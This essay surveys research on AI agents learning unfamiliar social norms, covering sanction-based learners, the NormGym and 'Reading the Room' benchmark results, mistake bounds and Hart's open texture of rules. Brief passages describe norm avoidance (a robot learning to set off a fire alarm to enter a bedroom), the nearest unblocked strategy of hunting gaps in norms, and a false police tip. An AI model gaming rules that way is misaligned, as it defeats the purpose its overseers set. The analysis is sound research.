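Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did not use sanctions as evidence, although a scolding would have shown that a duty existed even if people often failed to fulfil it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) made sanctions the main evidence. Their agents see every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict what the group would punish. The agent also gets a small reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing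 anything else.

In one of the games, berries grow faster when more of the field is planted in a single colour, but every agent would rather eat berries than plant them. Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more often and earned more. However, they sometimes settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because a few agents happened to plant blue early and the others began punishing anyone who didn't.

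When sanctions are public, an agent can learn a norm from other agents' violations without first violating it itself. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a shared database of drivers honking at one another, which driverless cars could use to adapt to each city's customs. With a similar database, a company could teach its whole fleet of delivery robots about a town's funeral custom after one robot offended the mourners. In the experiments, agents that learned only from the sanctions they observed themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those that saw every sanction.

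A weakness of learning from sanctions is that once agents stop doing something, nobody punishes it any more, so the classifier stops receiving examples of it. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped updating the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they instead let the updates continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but the classifiers may have forgotten which behaviour to punish, allowing it to return.

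An agent may also learn something other than the norm. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that training with penalties does not guarantee what a system learns, and proposes adding a supervisor that reasons about explicit norms and their exceptions. Even with a supervisor, the agent may learn to game the norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For example, a robot that is allowed to enter a bedroom without knocking during a fire alarm might learn to set off the alarm.

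### NormGym

The survey of everyday situations tested norms that language models could have learned from text. To measure normative competence, researchers need norms that no model could already know. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces 50 such norms for a simulated world of square cells. All are silly rules, and they fall into four families.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
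|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | People may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must bend to the left |
| Allocation | 11 | People in orange shirts must sit in the top-left area |

The agent under test joins a simulated café with five to nine scripted characters. It has its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Nobody tells it the norm, but a red X appears for one turn on anyone who violates it. At least one scripted character ignores the norm, so the agent can observe this sanction.

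The agent has 200 steps to learn. At each step, it chooses a move and states what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It can see a record of its last ten steps and of up to five earlier ones on which it was sanctioned. Li and colleagues then fix its final statement of the norm and test it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in a setting it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. Joint success requires the agent to complete both parts of its errand without any violations.

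| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new setting | Task success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempt for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0% | 0% | 100% |

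Task success gives half a point for each part of the errand, so Opus 5 must have finished the whole errand in at least 91 per cent of the café episodes. It therefore finished the errand but violated the norm in at least 36 per cent of them. It had little to gain from violating the norm deliberately, because a violation lost it 20 points, as many as it earned for the whole errand.

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm properly. It still failed in about one episode in eleven even when told, which is further evidence that knowing a norm does not guarantee following it.

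The human figure shows that people can solve these tasks, but not how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, an average of four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues reported only the best. The models' figures are averages over all their test episodes.

### Why the planner that ignores the norm always fails

In the last row of the table, an agent with no knowledge of the norm completed every task and violated the norm every time. This does not prove that such violations are inevitable, because the test design guaranteed the result. Li and colleagues arranged every test episode so that the shortest route to the goal violates the norm, and a planner that ignores the norm always takes the shortest route. For example, if nobody may leave by the bottom door, the agent has to sit in the seat nearest that door before it leaves.

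The researchers built premises 3 and 4 of the five-premise argument into the test. If they had put the seat next to a permitted door, the same planner would have conformed without knowing anything more. Their design is reasonable because it prevents an agent from passing by luck. But the zero does not measure how often an ignorant agent would violate norms in a real café, where many errands never conflict with a norm.

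Even in these episodes, an ignorant agent could avoid a violation by standing still, so joint success also requires it to complete the errand. Li and colleagues separately trained simpler agents by trial and error, with a million steps of practice on each norm. Without penalties, these agents completed nearly every errand in the café but rarely kept the norm. With penalties for violations and collisions, they spent about 55 per cent of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes they waited the whole time. Their joint success rate was 8 or 13 per cent, depending on the type of network.

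### What the models learned from

The three leading models' stated beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly changed, even though the models kept violating norms and being sanctioned. The beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw someone else sanctioned, and barely at all after it watched people follow the norm. These comparisons rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's grades of the beliefs. People checked 300 of the grades and agreed with about 70 per cent.

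In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody was allowed to move within six cells of a person from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation brings an immediate sanction, so one of those moves would have been enough to refute the inferred rule. The model revised it only after receiving a sanction itself. Human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

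Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can infer a norm just by watching others comply. A model that learns mainly from being sanctioned itself, however, will usually have to violate an unfamiliar norm before it can learn to follow it. For such a model, the claim about local ignorance is close to true in the settings that NormGym creates, even if the model learns well afterwards.

Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, the models added rules that did not exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final statement, and 43 per cent of all its rules were spurious. In one case, it correctly described how a queue should bend but invented a required exit route and several areas to keep out of.

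### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small language model that can process images, to learn norms better. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. Combining two exercises worked best. These were choosing a permitted move and judging whether somebody else's move violated the norm. On norms it had not seen, the trained model chose a correct move 57 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent. Its accuracy at judging other people's moves rose from 53 to 84 per cent.

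In the full test, however, the model's joint success rate rose only from zero to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 café episodes. It still hardly changed its beliefs after seeing how others behaved. The model could judge a move from a prepared record, but that did not make it good at gathering evidence and using it over a whole café visit. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

### Learning a rule from silence

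A red X shows exactly who broke the norm and when, but people's sanctions are often much less informative. In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested whether language models could learn norms from being ignored. A newcomer joins a debate with two other agents about difficult multiple-choice questions. The group has a hidden norm about how to write messages, such as including a star symbol or replacing "therefore" with the made-up word "plok". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

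The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the debates continue. Wynn and colleagues first gave it only a memory of its ten most recent debates. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

They then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They compared four designs:

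- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the style of earlier conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the norm, based on conversations that followed it, and then applies that description.
- The theory-of-mind module keeps a record of what each of the other agents seems to believe and expect.
- The contrastive module compares messages that received an answer with messages that the group ignored.

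All four methods did better than memory alone, but the results varied widely. Direct Edit followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer + Edit followed it 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Norms that required a small addition, such as a tick symbol, were much easier to follow than norms that required an exact count. Some differences had little to do with the rule itself. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B complied 62 per cent of the time if the word was "gramblix", but less than 2 per cent of the time if it was "zorbax".

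Memory alone may have failed partly because of the instructions. The memory-only newcomer was encouraged to find constructive ways to restart a stalled discussion, but its prompt did not mention that the group might have a norm. The models using Infer + Edit and the contrastive module were instructed to look for one, and agents in NormGym have to state a belief about the norm at every step. A care robot might therefore learn more if its designers told it that the lounge has unwritten rules, even if they could not say what they were.

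### Telling norms from habits

An agent learning unfamiliar norms can mistake other agents' habits for rules. Wynn and colleagues gave the other agents in the debate personal habits, such as using a particular word, which the group never enforced. The modules that were best at following the norm also copied the most habits. In one case, the theory-of-mind module correctly inferred that the norm required a lightning symbol, but also inferred that every message needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

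The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as beginning with a sonnet, so that copying them left less room for the answer and the norm. In earlier studies, children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. The modules, however, mostly kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

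Some of this copying follows from the modules' design. Direct Edit is instructed to match the patterns in earlier conversations, which include personal habits. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which use the group's responses, copied somewhat less but still often failed to separate the norm from the habits.

NormGym included a similar test with a different result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the scripted characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model still had perfect joint success on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors, and for one of them it interpreted the pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way.

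Several differences could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol mostly resisted the habits. It is a stronger model than those that powered the modules in the debates. It also received clearer feedback, since a red X identifies the offending move, whereas "No response" could refer to any feature of a message. Li and colleagues also tested only norms that the model had already mastered, so their result does not show how habits affect it when a norm is hard to learn. Testing the same model in both settings would help separate these explanations, but nobody has yet published such a test.

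### From the simulated café to the lounge

NormGym is easier than a real lounge in some ways, because its norms never change during an episode, sanctions are public and immediate, and the scripted characters behave consistently. In a real lounge, a resident might frown after the robot has left, or complain to the manager a week later. The debates capture some of this difficulty, but their norms are also fixed, and rules about symbols and invented words are very different from the customs of a care home.

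In other respects, the tests are harder than real life. A model could not guess from general knowledge that people may move only on even-numbered turns, but it might guess that an unfinished card game should stay on the table. Every NormGym test also puts the errand in conflict with the norm. Suppose only one in ten of the care robot's errands has such a conflict, and the robot violates the norm in 40 per cent of those, which is close to Opus 5's rate. It then has a 4 per cent chance of a violation on each errand. If it runs 20 errands a day and the chances are independent, it still has about a 56 per cent chance of at least one violation each day.

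Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models than the ones in these tests, and newer models may score much higher. But a higher score after 200 steps of practice would not measure how many norms a model broke while practicing. A manager who wants the robot to follow the residents' norms from its first day needs a model that can learn by watching.

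## Could better norm learning prevent violations in an open-ended environment?

Future models will probably learn unfamiliar norms better than those in NormGym did. Whether better learning could eliminate violations is easiest to answer in a closed setting, where the learner starts with a complete list of the possible norms.

### Fifty candidates and five mistakes

Suppose a care robot knows that exactly one of 50 candidate norms holds in the lounge, and each candidate classifies every action as permitted or forbidden. Whenever the robot considers an action, it predicts whether the action is permitted. A nurse then tells it the right answer, whether or not it took the action.

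Under these conditions, the robot can learn using the halving algorithm. It predicts whatever most of the surviving candidates imply, then discards every candidate that implied the wrong answer. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half of the candidates. Fifty candidates shrink to at most 25 after one mistake, then to at most 12, 6, 3 and 1. The last one must be the true norm, so the robot makes at most five mistakes, however long it works.

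Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia prove the general bound of at most log₂|H| mistakes for |H| candidates. Notes from the University of Wisconsin round it down to a whole number. The bound grows slowly and is only 19 mistakes for a million candidates.

Only some of these mistakes lead to violations. The robot violates a norm if it wrongly predicts that the residents permit something and then does it. If it wrongly predicts that they forbid something, it only misses a chance to be useful.

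### Learning only by acting

In a real lounge, people rarely comment on things that a robot leaves alone. Learning theorists call such one-sided feedback "apple tasting", because you find out whether an apple is rotten only if you bite it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. If officials keep the prisoner locked up, they never learn whether their prediction was right.

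Suppose a robot has narrowed the possible norms to two. One lets it water the plants on the windowsill, and the other reserves that job for a particular resident. Watering the plants may violate a norm, but if the robot never waters them and nobody mentions the subject, it will never learn which norm holds. A robot that learns only by acting therefore cannot guarantee both that it will never violate a norm and that it will eventually do everything the norms permit. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell similarly argue that if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, there is a limit to how well it can do compared with an agent that already knew the rule.

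Raman and colleagues count both violations and missed chances as mistakes. With a finite list of candidates, the worst-case total stays below a fixed limit. With an infinite list, it may also stay below a fixed limit, or it may grow in proportion to the number of steps or to its square root.

In one of the paper's examples, residents object to a robot touching exactly one of infinitely many objects. The robot can touch everything until somebody complains, and will violate the norm only once. In another example, the robot may touch at most one object. Suppose it encounters 100 objects 100 times each. If it tries each object once, it may commit 100 violations. If it touches nothing, it commits none, but may miss 100 chances to do something useful. Either total is the square root of the robot's 10,000 encounters.

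A robot can sometimes do better by choosing what to try first. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study learners that choose the order of their cases, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview. They find that the number of mistakes can grow in four ways, including a new one in which growth is slow, at most logarithmic.

Choosing the order would not help much with the 100 objects, but it would help a great deal with a noise limit. Suppose the residents tolerate noise up to a level the robot does not know. If its jobs arrive in the worst possible order, it may misjudge a fixed share of them indefinitely. If it can choose the order, it can start with the quietest job, move to louder ones, and stop at the first complaint. It then violates the norm at most once, and only slightly if each job is a little louder than the last.

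### Waiting until every candidate agrees

A more cautious robot would act only when every surviving candidate permitted the action. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners of this kind, which must not make mistakes but may answer "I don't know". The learner gives that answer when its candidates disagree, and is then told the correct answer, which lets it discard at least one candidate. With 50 candidates, it says "I don't know" at most 49 times and never makes a mistake.

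One example is a bar where a certain customer always starts a fight unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With 20 customers there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times. An owner who learned about each possible group of customers separately might have to say it more than a million times.

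The guarantee depends on somebody supplying the answer. If nobody tells the care robot about the plants, it will avoid violating the norm by leaving them alone for as long as it works there, but it will not learn the norm.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* shows how much a learner gains from being allowed even one mistake. In a simple version of their method with 50 candidates, the learner counts how many disagree with the majority. If at least eight do, it asks, and the answer eliminates at least eight candidates. If seven or fewer do, it follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, at most seven candidates remain, which the learner can settle by asking. A refined version needs only about √(2|H|) questions, where |H| is the number of candidates.

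| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed with 50 candidates | With 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 9,999 |
| One | about 10 | about 141 |
| As many as halving may make (5 or 13) | 0 | 0 |

These are worst cases, but a manager who insists on no violations at all may have to pay for a great many questions.

### What zero violations would require

The cautious robot can guarantee zero violations under three conditions:

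1. The true norm is among its candidates.
2. Every situation offers a permitted default action, such as leaving an object alone.
3. The robot can get a correct verdict without acting first.

If the first condition fails, the robot may not notice. Suppose all 50 candidates concern the card table, but the residents also have a norm about the armchair. Every candidate permits the robot to put a tray on the armchair, so it puts one there without asking. Li, Littman and Walsh acknowledge that a learner's answers may be wrong if the truth is not on its list.

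The second condition fails for duties such as fetching help after a fall, where waiting is a violation. A mentor can satisfy the third condition only if the mentor's verdicts are right. One wrong answer from a nurse may cause the robot to permanently discard the true norm.

Careful designers might satisfy all three conditions in a small, stable setting. This is harder in an open-ended environment, where people change their norms and keep encountering situations that their norms don't cover.

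### When people change a norm

Suppose the residents let the robot vacuum at any hour. Then a man who sleeps in the afternoons moves in, and within a day everyone expects quiet after two o'clock. Nobody tells the robot, and it starts vacuuming at three. It has learned the old norm perfectly, so it has no reason to ask. Better learning would not prevent this violation unless the robot received some sign of the change before three.

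A version of the halving calculation shows how mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the robot makes one prediction a day for three years, and the residents replace the norm 12 times, each time with another from the same list of 50. The nurse still gives the right answer after every prediction.

If she also announces each change, but not the new norm, the robot can restart the algorithm each time. It makes at most five mistakes in each of the 13 periods, or 65 in all. If nobody announces the changes, the robot has to consider every possible history of which norm came first, when the residents changed it and what they chose instead. There are about 2¹⁶⁵ such histories, so the bound rises to 165 mistakes, more than half of which come from not knowing when the norms changed.

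Small changes in norms are easier to track. If each norm can change into only one of four similar norms, the bound without announcements falls to 121. *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (2022) discusses similar bounds for targets that drift in small steps or move among a few fixed alternatives. In both cases, the bounds depend on how much the target moves and how many possibilities there were at the start.

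As long as the residents keep changing the norm at the same pace, none of these bounds levels off. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a target that can change at every step and gives limits on the learner's error rate at a given time. Violations can continue even when that rate is low. If each change has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing at least one violation before the robot catches up, 12 changes give a 93 per cent chance of at least one violation. If the changes never stop and the chance per change does not shrink, a violation is certain on the limit reading.

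A robot can't violate a prohibition that people have lifted, but if it learns only by acting, it may never find out that the prohibition is gone. Over the years, it could end up obeying more and more prohibitions that everybody else has forgotten.

### Different groups and conflicting norms

A robot may also meet several groups with different norms. If ten groups each follow their own norm from the list of 50, the bound for the closed case rises from five mistakes to 50. This assumes the robot can tell which group's norm applies. If it can't, it may draw the wrong conclusion about one group's norm from another group's complaint.

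Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. One supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group. One community might expect the agent to avoid a supplier whose staff do not respect anti-discrimination laws. Another might think a salesperson's opinions should not affect business. A third might expect the agent to reject anyone who brings personal attacks into commerce, whatever their target.

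Suppose the retailer belongs to two of these communities, and one would punish it for keeping the supplier while the other would punish it for dropping the supplier. Unless a further norm settles which community's norm takes priority, the agent will violate one of the two whatever it does, even if it knows both perfectly. That knowledge can still help it choose the less serious violation, explain its choice or warn the retailer in advance.

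### Cases that nobody has decided

Some situations are so new that nobody has decided how a norm applies to them. Suppose a town forbids people to take vehicles into its park, and a delivery robot knows this rule word for word. The robot's shortest route to a customer runs through the park. It has six wheels, is knee-high and moves at walking pace. The robot can't determine from the wording alone whether the rule applies to it.

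The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this rule famous in 1958. In the passage quoted in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*, he writes that the rule plainly covers cars, but asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concludes that a general word needs a "core of settled meaning", surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argues that clearer drafting cannot remove it. Rules for interpreting other rules also use general words, so they need interpreting too.

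Language is only part of the problem. Hart points out that rulemakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are partly undecided. When they exclude cars, they choose peace and quiet over the convenience of drivers. If a child then turns up with an electric toy car, they have to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's enjoyment. They had not settled this because the question had not come up. The council had not settled the question of the delivery robot either, so the robot could know everything the council had in mind and still find no answer.

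The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that even the core of a rule's meaning was settled. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. A robot that followed this advice might wrongly infer that the rule exists to prevent noise, and drive in quietly, when the council mainly wanted to keep toddlers from being knocked over.

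Two recent works apply these ideas to AI. *Metis AI* (2026) adds that people will always have legitimate disagreements about how to apply concepts such as fairness, so any fixed definition given to a machine will leave something out. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks at methods that train a model to follow written principles. Ambiguity can enter when people write the principles and again when someone applies them to examples. The model then trains on the inconsistent judgments that result. Most technical research focuses on the training step, after the ambiguity has entered.

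It is easy to exaggerate how often norms leave a question undecided. Hart thought some of his contemporaries did this because they studied the difficult disputes that reach appeal courts, whereas most rules are clear in most cases. If one delivery in 1,000 raises such a question, a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day will meet one about every 50 days.

It is also debatable whether driving through the park would be a violation. If the rule left the question open, the robot did not violate it, even if the council bans robots the next day. But some standards apply before anyone has spelled out what they require. Hart's example is the duty to take reasonable care. People may learn what that duty required of them only when a court rules that they have violated it. Better learning might help a robot predict such a ruling, but could not guarantee that the prediction would be right.

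The council could avoid the uncertainty by banning every robot from the park. Hart warns that such rigid rules settle future cases "in the dark". The ban would keep out a robot bringing a defibrillator to someone who had collapsed.

### Looking for a way around

A capable agent may also look for gaps in the norms. Suppose a delivery robot learns not to pass between the coffin and the family at a funeral. If it is still optimizing only for speed, it may pass between the family and their friends. After the friends complain, it may cut in just ahead of the coffin. AI safety researchers call each of these a "nearest unblocked strategy", meaning the plan most similar to the forbidden one among those the agent's constraints still allow.

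If the town's norm was always to leave the whole procession alone, the robot has learned it too narrowly, and better learning would help. But if the townspeople had never thought about the space ahead of the coffin, the robot has found a real gap, and they can close it only by extending the norm.

Rohin Shah discussed this problem after proposing norm-following as a way to make AI safe. He thought the problem was very likely to arise if designers built in norms that never changed, though it was too early to say how serious it would be. The approach might work if the norms could evolve, but they would have to evolve as fast as the world does. A town council that meets once a month will struggle to keep up with a system that can try a thousand new routes in a day, however well the system learns the existing norms.

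### The case for optimism

People learn norms fairly well in the same open-ended world. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) claims that anyone in her audience could work out the norms of any human community, at any time in history, by observing its members. Her example of rapid change in norms is mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that features common to human societies could help machines learn norms too. For example, communities tend to have many rules and recognisable authorities, so a newcomer can learn where to look for the norms.

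This is a good reason to expect systems to learn norms better, but not perfectly. People who move abroad usually learn the local norms, but most make embarrassing mistakes in the first month.

Machines can also share lessons across a fleet, as Vinitsky and colleagues suggested for driverless cars. If each of a town's 1,000 robots had to violate a new norm once to learn it, 12 new norms would lead to 12,000 violations. If every robot learned immediately from the first scolding for each norm, there would be only 12. However, many robots may violate a norm before anyone scolds the first one, and a norm learned in one town may not apply in the next.

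### Institutions that agents can consult

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose giving agents somewhere to ask about norms, and would adapt some existing services to do so. The authorities that certify websites could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour, and reputation systems could record how it has behaved.

They would also create what they call Model Specification Institutions. Each would bring together citizens or experts, selected by democratic procedures rather than by AI developers, to write and update a document about acceptable conduct. The institution would also publish examples for training and run or support a service that agents could query before acting. The service could pass a hard question to a human jury, or predict the jury's verdict using a model that the institution regularly checked against real cases.

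In one of their examples, an association of retailers agrees that its members' agents will not give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers. An elected official then urges a retailer's agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The general rule may be enough for the agent to refuse. If the official instead accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent may need to ask whether the accusation has been legally established and whether the labour rules are themselves in dispute.

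Such an institution would address several of the problems above. Agents could get verdicts without acting first, and the service could announce changes in norms. A jury could also decide a new case, such as the delivery robot in the park, before any robot entered. Hart describes an older version of this arrangement. When a legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate", he says, it may be best to delay penalties until an official body has specified what that means.

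But an agent has to realise there is something to ask about. The robot that put a tray on the armchair had no doubts, so it would not have consulted anyone. Predicted verdicts will also sometimes be wrong. If 1 per cent are wrong and a robot asks 20 questions a day, it will get a wrong answer about once every five days.

An official verdict may also differ from the norm that people enforce. If a jury decides that robots may cross funeral processions after a two-minute wait, but mourners still shout at robots that do, a robot that waits and then crosses will follow the verdict but violate the mourners' norm.

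A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions that relied on AI agents could gradually lose touch with people. Hadfield replied that agents can follow human institutions without helping to run them, and that she wants juries of ordinary people to help judge AI conduct. She agreed that artificial entities can greatly affect institutions, citing the political influence of corporations. If AI agents came to influence the juries' decisions, following those decisions would be weaker evidence that the agents were following human norms.

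### Rare, minor and repaired violations

If zero violations is unrealistic, designers could aim to make violations rare, keep them minor and repair the damage. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose a measure called sanction regret, which suits the aim of making violations rare. It counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would have by following the group's established pattern of behaviour, with less weight on later acts. It includes acts that nobody notices, so an agent cannot improve its score by hiding them.

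Sanction regret is a count, so it does not measure how serious violations are. A robot that clears away ten card games would score worse than one that reveals a single resident's diagnosis, although most people would prefer the first robot. Designers would also need to weigh each violation by the harm it does and by how much of that harm the robot can undo.

Some violations cannot be repaired, and Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent cannot safely learn about those by trial and error alone. A robot could learn norms about cards and cushions from complaints, but ask before it touched medicines or discussed anyone's health. Designers could also prevent it from taking some actions.

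This division is easier for the most serious norms, because people can often state them in advance. Hart says a simple rule against killing works because very few circumstances change how we view killing, and the exceptions are fairly easy to describe. Open texture causes more trouble for standards such as reasonable care, where the right answer depends on many details.

However, a robot that does not know a norm may also not know how much it matters. It may mistake an urn on the mantelpiece for a dusty vase. If it empties and washes the urn, somebody's husband's ashes are lost permanently. To be safe, the robot would have to ask about anything it could not restore, including many things that turn out to be rubbish.

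Repair also depends on someone noticing and reporting the violation, which took two months after Claude's false police tip. A resident who has trouble speaking may never complain, so few complaints could mean that the robot behaves well or that it mostly offends people who don't complain.

Designers who adopt this aim concede that the robot will violate some norms however well it learns. They also expose particular people to the mistakes it learns from. If a company sends the robot to 500 care homes and shares what it learns among them, the residents of the first home put up with mistakes that the other 499 may avoid.
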